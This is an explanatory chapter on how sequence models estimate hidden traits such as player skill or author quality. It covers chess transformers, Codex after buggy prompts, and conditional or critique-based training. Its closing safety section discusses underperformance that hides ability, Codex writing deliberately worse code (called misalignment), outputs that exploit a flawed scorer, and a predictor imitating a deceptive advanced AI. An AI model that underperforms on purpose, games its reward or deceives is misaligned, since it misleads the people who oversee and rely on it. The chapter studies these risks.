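Unlike Lee and colleagues' Atari recordings, chess transcripts and computer programs usually have no return labels. Their quality still varies with the skill of the people who produced them, and a model can predict them better if it estimates that skill. Researchers have looked for such estimates mainly in chess models, because ratings measure players' skill and engines (programs that play far better than people) can evaluate every move.

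### Estimating who is playing

Suppose half the players in a collection of chess games are strong and half are weak. In any position, a strong player finds the right move with probability 0.9 and a weak player with probability 0.5. The transcripts don't include the players' strength, so before a player's first move, the best prediction is the average, a 0.7 probability of the right move.

Three right moves in a row have a probability of $0.9^3 = 0.729$ for a strong player and $0.5^3 = 0.125$ for a weak one. After seeing them, we should put the probability that the player is strong at

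$$\frac{0.729}{0.729 + 0.125} \approx 0.85,$$

and the chance of a right fourth move at $0.85 \times 0.9 + 0.15 \times 0.5 \approx 0.84$. After three wrong moves, the comparison is between $0.1^3 = 0.001$ and 0.125. The probability of a strong player falls below 1%, and the chance of a right fourth move falls to about 50%.

More generally, let $k$ stand for a type of player, $\pi_k$ for that type's policy and $h_t$ for the game up to step $t$. The ideal prediction is

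$$P(a_t \mid h_t) = \sum_k P(k \mid h_t)\,\pi_k(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad P(k \mid h_t) \propto P(k)\prod_{i<t}\pi_k(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The prediction is an average over the possible types of player, and each type's weight depends on how well it explains the moves so far. Statisticians call $k$ a latent variable because it influences the data but never appears in them.

Training for accurate prediction favours this calculation. After three right moves, a model that still predicted 70% would have an average loss of 0.49 on the fourth move, compared with 0.44 for a model that predicted 84%. After three wrong moves, the average loss would be 0.78 for a prediction of 70% and 0.69 for a prediction of 50%. The same reasoning supports Chen and colleagues' suggestion that a Decision Transformer uses past steps to identify the policy behind an episode.

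An accurate skill estimate can also make a model play worse. After three wrong moves, the ideal predictor plays a wrong move half the time, although it could imitate a strong player.

### Authors as latent variables

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, extends this idea from chess players to everyone who writes. The essay describes a writer as someone with beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, who forms an intention $I$ and then produces an utterance $U$:

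$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p(I \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p(U \mid I).$$

A language model trains only on text. Andreas claims that current models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced that text, and that these representations influence what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions influence what the person says.

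Andreas illustrates the claims with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and a third believe both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small network to predict them. A linear classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type, 89% of its output matched that type.

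In a 2017 study that Andreas retells, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and predicted whether the missing rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Fixing this unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

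The encyclopedia is an easy case, with only three kinds of author and no goals. Andreas stresses that the results from real models concern narrow aspects of beliefs and goals and do not show a general ability to represent them. The essay's opening samples come from text-davinci-002, which was further trained to follow instructions, so they are poor evidence for what text prediction alone produces.

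### A skill estimate learned from moves alone

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for a skill estimate in models that had never received a rating. The two models, transformers with 8 and 16 layers, were trained on 16 million games from Lichess. Their input was game notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and they learned only to predict the next character. They started with random weights and no built-in rules of chess, but after training at least 99.6% of their moves were legal. Every game in a sample of 100 had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the models were not just reproducing training games.

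Chess players' skill is usually expressed as an Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. Karvonen had the ratings for all the games but used them only after training, to fit linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that estimates a quantity from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. The first probe estimated the white player's rating between turns 25 and 35, with an average error of 150 points. A probe on a network with random weights did not do much worse, with an average error of 215 points. This was partly because the ratings in most of the games were between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle was usually close.

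Karvonen therefore tried a clearer contrast, between players below 1550 and players above 2050. The probe classified 90.5% correctly in the 16-layer model and 88.6% in the 8-layer model. In untrained networks of the same sizes, it reached 69.3% and 70.2%, because even an untrained network passes on some information from its input that a probe can use. Training added about 20 percentage points. Since the test leaves out everyone between 1550 and 2050, it doesn't measure how well the models distinguish players of similar strength.

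A probe may also find information that the network itself never uses. To test whether the models used their skill estimate, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, then subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a skill vector $v$, which changes the activations $x$ to

$$x' = x + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the model play like a stronger player, and a negative one like a weaker player. The models played 5,000 games in each setting against the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level, which has a rating of about 1300. The table shows the win rates in per cent, with a draw counting as half a win.

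| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The drops in the last column are weak evidence, because damaging a network in almost any way makes it play worse, although over 98% of the moves remained legal. Improvements are harder to produce by accident, but those from the normal starting position were small, and Karvonen reports the best of several settings, which tends to exaggerate small gains. Karvonen suggests that the models had little room to improve because the average rating in the training games, 1690, was already above their playing strength.

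The improvement after random moves is much larger and fits the worked example well. Twenty random moves look like terrible play, so an accurate predictor should continue the game as terrible players would. Consistent with this, the probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Adding the skill vector restored much of the lost ability. The vector probably also includes other differences between the strong and weak games, such as their openings, but a preference for certain openings seems unlikely to help after 20 random moves.

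The mistake resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. A random number generator chose the first 20 moves, so they contain no information about the skill of whoever plays next, but the model continues as if the same player had made them.

### A model that receives the rating

Maia-2, another chess transformer, receives both players' ratings as inputs, so it doesn't need to estimate their skill. The ratings are grouped into 11 bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. For a given position, Maia-2 predicts the move that a person at that level would play, including mistakes. The rating therefore has much the same role as the target return in a Decision Transformer.

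A rating is in one respect a better label than a game's result. A player may win by luck, for instance because the opponent overlooked a reckless trap. A rating summarises many games and contains no information about what this particular opponent will overlook, so it comes close to satisfying Paster and colleagues' condition for reliable labels.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, examined what changes inside Maia-2 when a user lowers the rating. The model might stop representing a threat on the board, or it might represent the threat and still predict a bad move. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating but predicts the best move from some higher rating upward. They defined a blunder as a move that reduces the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

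Probes for 172 concepts that a program can check on the current board, such as a knight fork or a piece with more attackers than defenders, averaged about 96% accuracy at every rating. Probes fitted to activations from the highest rating still reached about 93% when tested on activations from the lowest.

Maia-2's design makes this stability less surprising. One part of the network encodes the board before the ratings enter, and the ratings then affect only how the attention layers combine the resulting features. Facts about the board can easily survive that step. The concepts also exclude anything that requires looking several moves ahead, which is a large part of what separates experts from novices.

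In a second experiment, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the output layer, which converts the final activations into move probabilities and contains 8.2% of the weights, making a separate copy for each of 71 concepts. They trained each copy on positions where the low-rated blunder ignored the concept and the best move dealt with it. The correct answer was always the move that Maia-2 already predicted at its highest rating. In a third experiment, they amplified the internal features most closely associated with each concept, without retraining Maia-2. The table shows how often the model found the best move, in per cent.

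| Rating | Original | Output layer retrained | Features amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 82.8 | 42.7 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 85.4 | 57.3 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 87.0 | 69.8 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 88.3 | 81.9 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 91.2 | 90.7 |

The starting figure of 14.4% is low because the researchers selected positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at the lowest rating, but the increase to 82.8% is still striking. Output layers trained only on the highest-rated activations also scored 80.0% in the lowest band, which suggests that the increase did not come mainly from retraining the output layer to cope with low-rated activations. In a control for the third experiment, amplifying random features raised the score only to 16.3%.

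However, the retrained layers do not play well in general. When Jiao and colleagues tested each layer on positions about other concepts, it did worse on average than the original in every band except the lowest. Choosing the right layer for a position also requires knowing which threat matters there, which is already a big hint in chess.

With this reservation, the experiments show that weak play can hide considerable ability. The activations that lead to a novice's blunder contain most of the information a simple output layer needs to find the best move, so testing Maia-2 at a low rating would badly underestimate what the network can do after a small change. Maia-2 predicts blunders at low ratings because novices make them, and nothing suggests that it hides its ability on purpose. Jiao and colleagues caution that language models may not adapt to a requested skill level in the same way.

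### Playing better than the training data

A model can outplay everyone in its training data without estimating anyone's skill. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess transformers on Lichess games between players rated no higher than a set limit. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of around 1500, but the model with a limit of 1500 did not outplay the players in its data.

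The models reached these ratings only at a low temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move with the probability it assigns to that move, while near 0 it almost always plays the most probable one. Suppose ten players face the same position, four find the right move and the other six each make a different mistake. A model that predicts these players accurately plays the right move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. Near 0 it almost always plays the right move, because that move is more common than any single mistake. Low temperature therefore works like a vote in which the most common move wins. If all six players had made the same mistake, the model would almost always make it at a low temperature.

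Zhang and colleagues prove that temperature 1 is not enough in a simplified setting where all $n$ players are equally likely to have produced any example. With $R(f_i)$ for the average reward of player $i$, the average reward of a perfect imitator is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i),$$

which can't exceed that of the best player. They mention that a model that weights the players by the evidence might escape this limit, but leave the analysis to future work.

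In games by the model with the 1000 limit, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 increased the share of best moves from 22.6% to 29.6%. Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that low temperature mainly removes occasional blunders. To explain why the 1500 model did not surpass its data, Zhang and colleagues point out that players' choices in common positions were less varied in that dataset. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated one who makes scattered mistakes, while 1500-rated players may share more of their mistakes. With only three datasets, this explanation is a plausible guess.

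Low temperature can also hide a low skill estimate. In the worked example, even weak players find the right move half the time. If their mistakes are spread over several moves, the right move is still the most probable one after three blunders, and a model sampled at a very low temperature will play it. So the effect of a skill estimate on play depends on how the program picks moves from the model's predictions.

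### Buggy prompts and buggy code

If a program contains mistakes, its author is probably more likely to make further ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) tested whether buggy code in the prompt similarly makes Codex, a GPT language model that OpenAI trained further on public code from GitHub, more likely to write bugs. The researchers took 30 programming problems and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each. Most of these programs ran normally but gave a wrong answer, for instance because a count was off by one. The researchers then gave Codex each of 158 problems, preceded by three other problems with either correct or buggy solutions, and ran tests on the programs it wrote.

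Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was larger for larger models. Instructing it to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. With no examples, Codex also wrote worse code than it was capable of.

The researchers thought it unlikely that the buggy examples had confused the model by being too unusual, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug. They classified the result as misalignment, which by their definition requires that a model can do what the user wants and can tell when the user wants it. Codex met the first condition because it wrote better code when given correct examples. For the second, they assumed that a little extra training would teach it to recognise a request for correct code, but they did not test this.

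The latent-variable account explains the result if Codex treats bugs as evidence of a careless programmer. A simpler explanation is that Codex learned that bugs tend to follow bugs, without representing a programmer. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, describes the result in this simpler way, as unwanted imitation of the training data. Telling the two explanations apart would require something like Karvonen's probes and skill vector.

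The growing gap also doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are more sensitive to buggy examples. *Inverse Scaling* notes that larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones after buggy prompts. If buggy examples always reduced a model's success rate by a third, a small model would drop from 12% to 8% and a large one from 30% to 20%. The gap would grow from 4 to 10 points even though both models were equally sensitive to the examples.

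Two later studies address similar questions but do not repeat the experiment. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, put the bug in the unfinished program itself, for example by changing an operator. A single potential bug cut the share of tests passed by CodeGen-2B-mono's programs by more than half. But a program that already contains a mistake is harder for a good programmer to finish too, so the model may have done worse without lowering its estimate of the author's skill.

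More recently, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models real Java code up to a line that had once contained a bug and asked them to continue. GPT-4 produced the correct line in 12.27% of these cases, compared with 29.85% for ordinary code. On average, 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, rising to 82.61% for GPT-4o. The models may have memorised the old code, or the wrong line may be more predictable, as when a programmer repeats `p1` where `p2` belongs. Neither explanation requires the model to judge the author. Several of these models were also chat models, whose training had already included rewards, and newer models are better at programming than all of them. The size of the original effect in today's models is therefore unknown.

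The Codex paper proposed, as one remedy, labelling the training code by quality and then asking the model for high-quality code. This would make the latent variable an explicit input, like the rating in Maia-2.

### Skill estimates and reward estimates

The ideal predictor in the worked example does not use the fact that some moves are right and others wrong. Every number would stay the same if we replaced "right" and "strong" with arbitrary labels. The same calculation could distinguish two chess clubs with different favourite openings. A skill estimate is an estimate of what kind of player is playing, so a model could have one without representing what the players are trying to achieve.

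Andreas's definitions make skill and desire easy to confuse. The essay suggests that a desire is, in general, a part of an agent's state that is informative about its actions but independent of its observations. A chess player's skill fits this description equally well, even though weak and strong players both want to win.

The best way for a model to predict strong players' moves in unfamiliar positions may be to work out which moves lead to a win. Karvonen's games with random openings are some evidence that the models do more than recall what strong players did, because strong players rarely reach such positions and the skill vector still helped. The models must have learned something that distinguishes better moves from worse ones. It might be an evaluation of the position, which would be close to a reward estimate, or a collection of good habits such as defending attacked pieces.

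Zhang and colleagues found weak evidence that their model evaluates positions. When they plotted its final activations on a two-dimensional map, positions with similar winning chances tended to lie close together. Such a map can't show whether the model uses this information to choose moves. The training data also included some explicit information about reward, because each transcript contained the result of the game, which the model learned to predict. If the result had come first, it could have served as a target return.

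To show that a chess model uses a reward estimate, researchers would have to find its estimate of the winning chances, change it and see whether the model's moves change accordingly. Similar searches for value signals have begun in general language models. Even if a chess model passed this test, that would not make it a reward maximiser. In Maia-2, a probe can detect a threat to the queen at every rating, but at a low rating the model may still predict a move that loses the queen, because a novice would probably play it.

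## Language models trained on quality labels and written feedback

Researchers have trained language models on ordinary text with quality labels like those the Codex paper proposed for code. The labels range from a single "good" marker to a written critique. This applies hindsight labelling to language, with a passage as the episode and a judgement of the finished passage as the return.

Text is easier than games or robots in one respect. Chance can affect what happens after a robot acts, but a language model writes every word of its own answer. If a scoring program always gives the same answer the same score, no answer can mislead the model by scoring well through luck. Scores can again depend on luck if the judge is inconsistent or another person takes part in the conversation.

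### Conditional training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used quality labels from the very start of a language model's training. Their method, conditional training, has five steps:

1. A program splits every training document into segments, which are sentences in prose and lines in code.
2. A scoring program gives each segment $x^i$ a reward $R(x^i)$.
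3. If the reward reaches a threshold $t$, the program puts a "good" marker before the segment. Otherwise it puts a "bad" marker there.
4. The model learns to predict the marked text, token by token.
5. To generate text, the researchers give the model a "good" marker and let it continue.

Suppose a forum post reads "Thanks for the recipe. Mine came out flat. Only an idiot forgets the yeast." The first two sentences get a "good" marker and the third a "bad" one. The model trains on all three, so it can still learn from the third sentence that bread needs yeast, but it learns to expect insults mainly after a "bad" marker.

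With $c^i$ for the marker of segment $i$, the model maximises

$$\log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots, c^n, x^n).$$

The model learns to predict the quality markers along with the rest of the text, whereas a Decision Transformer receives returns only as inputs. Before each sentence, the model therefore also estimates whether that sentence will be good. During generation, the researchers blocked both markers after the opening one so that the model could not insert a "bad" marker and then write text to match it.

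Korbak and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of unwanted text: offensive language, personal information such as names and phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the PEP 8 style guide. For each, they trained models with 124 million weights on 3.3 billion tokens. A sentence counted as good only if a classifier gave it a toxicity probability of 0.00056 or less, and a single detected name or style violation was enough for a "bad" marker.

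Ordinary training produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and conditional training reduced this to 0.0011. In a further test, another language model spent ten rounds writing prompts designed to provoke bad output. For toxicity and personal information, the conditionally trained models still scored up to ten times better than ordinary ones, but their scores worsened from round to round without levelling off.

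The same classifiers supplied the training labels and the test scores, so these figures partly measure agreement with the classifiers. An offensive sentence that a classifier misses gets a "good" marker in training and a good score in the test.

### Comparison with filtering and fine-tuning

An alternative to conditional training is filtering, which discards documents with a low average reward and trains repeatedly on the rest. It corresponds to cloning only the best episodes, which did about as well as return-conditioning on many robot tasks. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, filtering also reduced unwanted text considerably, and it did so more than conditional training for Python style. But it damaged the model's general abilities more than any other method in two of the three tasks.

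The researchers measured general ability mainly by the KL divergence from a much larger OpenAI model, GPT-3 or Codex. They note that this measure favours models trained in the ordinary way. In a more direct test, predicting the last word of a passage, conditional training did slightly better than ordinary training. It did worse on programming problems, where only filtering matched ordinary training when the models had 100 attempts per problem.

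Conditional training probably has an advantage over filtering because it keeps the bad text, and even an offensive comment can teach a model grammar and facts. Brandfonbrener and colleagues had made a similar point about robots, where low-return episodes can still teach a network how the environment works.

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether labels can be introduced partway through training. They trained models normally for 50% or 90% of the training run, then switched to conditional training for the rest. The score for personal information was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the second half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. (The paper's text gives 3.3 billion tokens of fine-tuning for the last figure, apparently an error for about 300 million.) After ten rounds of hostile prompts, a model trained with labels throughout did as badly as a fine-tuned model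 did after one round.

Part of the gap may come from the switch itself. The models' performance dropped for about the first 100 million tokens after the researchers introduced the new markers, which is a third of the shorter fine-tuning period. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method companies used to improve their chat models. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but excluded it because their results were not competitive. The experiment therefore shows that early labels work better than late ones, but not that they work better than reinforcement learning from human feedback.

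These models were very small even by 2023 standards. As evidence from a larger model, Korbak and colleagues cite the technical report on Google's PaLM 2, which describes good results in controlling toxicity when only a fraction of the training data had toxicity markers.

### Sorting the model's own text by reward

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, started from a finished model, GPT-2, and improved it with its own output, much as upside-down reinforcement learning does. Their program repeats three steps:

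- The model writes continuations of many prompts, and a scoring program adds them to a pool with their rewards.
- The program sorts the pool by reward and divides it into $K$ equal groups, each with its own marker, from $r_1$ for the lowest rewards to $r_K$ for the highest.
- The model trains on all groups, predicting each continuation from the prompt and the group's marker.

The model always starts new continuations from the top marker. Suppose the pool contains 100 continuations and $K = 5$, so the best 20 have the marker $r_5$. If the model then writes 100 better ones, the best 40 of these get $r_5$, and the old top group falls to $r_3$. Because the top marker always means "among the best fifth so far", the user doesn't have to choose a numerical target. Choosing one had been a recurring problem with Decision Transformers.

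For a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y$ from group $k$, training maximises the average of

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r_k)\big),$$

where $p_0$ is the original model. The first term is ordinary text prediction, and the second penalises the new model for departing from the old one.

The main experiment used prompts that often lead to offensive continuations. The reward came from Perspective API, a Google service that rates toxicity. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, and a low value usually means fluent writing.

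| Model | At least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| DExperts (adjusts word probabilities during writing) | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 |

Quark's lead over PPO is less certain than it appears in the table, because the toxicity ratings again came from the service that had supplied the rewards. When people compared the two models' continuations of these prompts, they judged each model's less toxic in 12% of cases. On prompts for stories, they judged Quark's less toxic in 15% of cases and PPO's in 8%. Overall, Quark seems to have done about as well as reinforcement learning and, according to Lu and colleagues, with fewer parameters and less training time.

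Lu and colleagues also varied the marker and found that, at every stage of training, toxicity fell steadily from the lowest marker to the highest. The model's output therefore depended on the whole scale of markers, unlike the robot policies that responded to a target return at only two levels.

Further tests changed one part of the method at a time, on a separate set of prompts.

| Text collected with | Groups used in training | At least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity |
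|---|---|---|---|
| Top marker | All | 3.5% | 12.7 |
| Top marker | Best only | 1.4% | 21.9 |
| No marker | Best only | 14.6% | 14.2 |
| Original GPT-2 | All | 18.3% | 12.5 |

Training on the best group alone reduced toxicity further but made the text much less fluent and much more repetitive, probably because the model overfitted to a small set of examples. The gap between the second and third rows is odd, since a marker that never varies carries no information about quality. The last row shows how much the method gains from new text. If all the continuations came from the original GPT-2, the top marker could never represent anything better than the best fifth of that model's output.

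Each marker has its own set of learned numbers. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the sets for low-reward markers before releasing such a model, so that users can't request toxic text directly. They expect this to make such text rarer but not to eliminate it.

### Text adventures

Quark treats a whole continuation as one action, so it has no return-to-go. *Long-Context Language Decision Transformers and Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (Gontier, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) applied return-conditioning to text adventures, where a player reads a scene description and types commands such as "open chest". A vocabulary of about 2,000 words and a limit of four words per command allow about $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ commands. The researchers started from a pretrained language model because it should already have learned basic facts, such as that doors open and fire burns.

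The games come from Jericho, a collection of 33 text adventures with a complete solution for each. To get more varied data, the researchers followed a game's solution part of the way and then took 100 random steps, repeating this at every 5% of the solution's length. They trained a single model on recordings from several games.

They also compared four numbers that could serve as the condition. For the delivery robot that earned rewards of 1, 0 and 2, these would be:

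| Condition | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-to-go | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Next reward | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Final score | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average reward per remaining step | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The researchers expected the next reward to encourage quick gains and the final score to encourage longer games with higher totals. According to the paper, the three alternatives worked significantly better than the return-to-go.

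Like Lee and colleagues' Atari model, this one predicts its own condition $g$ from the current observation $o$, with an exponential weight in favour of high values. Instead of drawing a value at random, however, the program takes the one with the highest weighted probability:

$$g = \arg\max_g \; P_\theta(g \mid o)\, e^{\alpha g}.$$

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 to final scores of 20%, 50% and 80% of the maximum. If $g$ is measured as a fraction of the maximum, the program picks 20% with $\alpha = 0$, 50% with $\alpha = 10$ and 80% with $\alpha = 20$. The paper calls this weighting exponential tilt, and increasing $\alpha$ makes the program request higher scores even when they are less probable.

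Training the model to also predict the next description of the scene improved its play, even though the program didn't use those predictions during the game. Gontier and colleagues report the highest scores of any method they examined on some of the hardest games, including *Enchanter*. However, the comparison favours their model because its training data followed the official solutions, while the earlier methods learned by playing. The model may have scored well as much by recalling a solution as by responding to the requested score.

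### Written critiques as the condition

A score loses most of what a reader might say about a text. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of two critiques, one calling an answer redundant but correct and the other calling a different answer compact but full of typos. Both critiques might become a reward of 0.8, so Luo and colleagues use the critique itself as the label.

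In this method, a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ writes an answer $o$ to an instruction $x$, and a person or another language model writes a critique $c$ of the answer. During training, the model receives the critique followed by the instruction and learns to predict the answer. After training, the user writes the critique they would like the answer to receive, such as "correct, efficient and compact", and the model generates an answer to match.

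With unlimited data and perfect prediction, the result follows the same formula as conditioning on a return:

$$\pi(o \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\, p_{\text{env}}(c \mid x, o),$$

where $p_{\text{env}}$ is the probability that the critic writes $c$ about answer $o$. Suppose the reference model writes a correct, compact program 2% of the time, a correct but long one 60% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. The critic writes "correct and compact" about 90% of the compact programs, 5% of the long ones and none of the wrong ones. A model asked for this critique then writes a compact program with probability

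$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.05} = 37.5\%.$$

This is a large improvement on 2%, but the critic's occasional mistakes about long programs still account for most of the output.

Luo and colleagues hope that the model can also carry out requests that never appeared as critiques. Image generators can draw a banana surfing on the ocean because they have learned about bananas and surfing separately. A language model might similarly combine "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" into an answer that is correct, compact and free of typos. The formula does not guarantee this because it covers only critiques in the data, so the ability would have to come from what the model already learned about the meaning of words.

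In a second phase, the model writes answers in response to positive critiques, the critic writes new critiques of those answers, and the model trains on both. If the user asks for a short answer and the model writes a long one, the program stores it with the critique "too long", just as Online Decision Transformers store an episode with the return it actually achieved. In pilot experiments, the method matched or exceeded two methods based on numerical rewards: fine-tuning on selected good answers, and GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models.

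Training without scalar rewards still requires someone to judge every answer, and the user has to choose which judgement to request. If the reference model is already a chat model, earlier training with rewards may have shaped its ability to interpret critiques.

Another way to train on critiques is to give the model a first attempt and a critique of it, and train it to produce the revised answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with language as feedback, places such methods at one end of a spectrum because they keep the whole critique, and methods that reduce each judgement to a number at the other. The survey warns that a model trained this way may learn to follow every critique, including wrong ones. In Luo and colleagues' method, a wrong critique instead mislabels the answer that the model is learning to predict.

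### Conditioning compared with KL-regularised reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a KL penalty for departing from the original model. We can compare this method with conditioning by how far each moves the output from that of the original model.

Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, and suppose we condition on its output being among the best fraction $p$ by reward. Each of the best outputs becomes $1/p$ times as likely, and the others become impossible. The KL divergence from the original model is therefore

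$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{best}} \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi_0(y)/p}{\pi_0(y)} = \log \frac{1}{p}.$$

Conditioning on the top half of samples by reward gives a distribution with a KL divergence of 0.7 nats from the original. The divergence is 2.3 nats for the top 10% and 4.6 nats for the top 1%. It depends only on the fraction, not on how high the best rewards are.

Regularised reinforcement learning instead maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, and its solution is

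$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Here the size of the reward matters, and a single output with an enormous reward can dominate. Suppose ordinary outputs have a reward of 0, the best 1% have a reward of 10, and one output in a million is nonsense that the scoring program mistakenly scores at 100.

| Method | Frequency of the nonsense output | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0001% | 0 |
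| Conditioning on the top 1% | 0.01% | 4.6 nats |
| Regularised, $\beta = 10$ | 2% | 0.2 nats |
| Regularised, $\beta = 7.5$ | 38% | 4.5 nats |
| Regularised, $\beta = 5$ | 99.8% | 13.8 nats |

At about the same KL divergence, the regularised model produces the nonsense several thousand times as often as the conditioned one, because its objective is to get as much reward as possible for each nat of divergence. This is good only if the reward is right. If the rare output were a brilliant proof, conditioning on the top 1% would almost never produce it.

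The two methods are nevertheless close relatives. Luo and colleagues show that conditioning on a positive critique $c^+$ is the exact solution of a regularised problem with $\beta = 1$ and the reward

$$R(o) = \log p_{\text{env}}(c^+ \mid x, o).$$

An answer that always receives the critique has a reward of 0, and one that receives it half the time has a reward of −0.7. Because probabilities can't exceed 1, rewards can't exceed 0, so no answer can dominate through an extreme score. The important difference between the methods is therefore the reward each one uses, not whether it "optimises".

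The choice of target can also remove the difference. Kumar and colleagues and Lee and colleagues weighted high returns exponentially, which brings back the regularised solution and its sensitivity to extreme rewards. Asking for the top 1% keeps the limit of $1/p$, but only for one round. If a program repeatedly trains the model on the best 1% of its latest output, the nonsense rises from one in a million outputs to one in ten thousand, then to one in a hundred, and makes up all of the output after the third round.

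### Is conditioning safer?

The limit of $1/p$ is the basis of a safety argument. People sometimes leave things they care about out of a reward. For example, a cleaning robot's reward may count the dirt it removes but not the vases it breaks. If no human cleaner in the recordings broke a vase, a return-conditioned model will rarely break one, even when the user asks for a very clean room. A reward maximiser has no such restraint and may learn to break vases if that saves time. The recordings thus contain some human values that nobody wrote into the reward. Training on recordings also avoids harmful experiments, but so do other offline methods.

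Supporters of conditioning also expect more varied output, since a conditioned model should reproduce the whole range of good answers instead of converging on the one with the highest reward. There is little evidence for this. Lu and colleagues measured variety by the share of distinct word pairs and triples. On the toxicity prompts, Quark and PPO both scored 0.80 for pairs and 0.84 for triples, slightly below GPT-2's 0.85 for each. Quark is an imperfect test of conditioning because it also uses repeated rounds and a KL penalty, but Korbak and colleagues also found slightly less variety with conditional training than with ordinary training.

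One objection is that the argument assumes accurate prediction in familiar situations. A network may behave very differently in a room unlike any in its recordings, or when the user asks for a score that no recorded person reached. In the second case, $p$ is 0 in the data, so the limit of $1/p$ no longer applies. Supporters reply that image and text generators usually produce normal-looking output from nonsense prompts, so a conditioned model might at least fail in a familiar way. This offers little reassurance about a robot, which can break a vase by departing slightly from normal movement.

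If a user asks a language model for superhuman quality, such as a better scientific paper than any person has written, the most plausible author may be an advanced AI system. In that case, an accurate predictor would imitate what such a system might write, including any deception the predictor considers likely. Asking only for quality that people regularly achieve avoids this problem but limits what the model can do.

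A model restricted to human recordings will not go far beyond the best humans, so some proposals let it continue training on its own episodes. Its own output is not enough for this. If a model trains on unselected samples from itself, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

It also doesn't help if the model generates the rewards itself, because the rewards and answers together are just another sample from the model. To improve, the model needs outside information, such as a game's real score or a critic's judgement. Online Decision Transformers, Quark and Luo and colleagues' method all have such a source, but a model can also use it to find outputs that score higher than they deserve.

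The hope is that such outputs would spread slowly enough for people to notice and penalise them. They spread more slowly when selection is weaker: nonsense that starts as one output in a million takes over in three rounds if each round keeps the top 1%, but needs about twenty if each keeps the top half. Keeping a fixed share of human recordings in the training data would slow the change further. These measures don't address the possibility that a network predicts human behaviour through some internal planning process, which might produce very different behaviour in new situations.

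### The shutdown game

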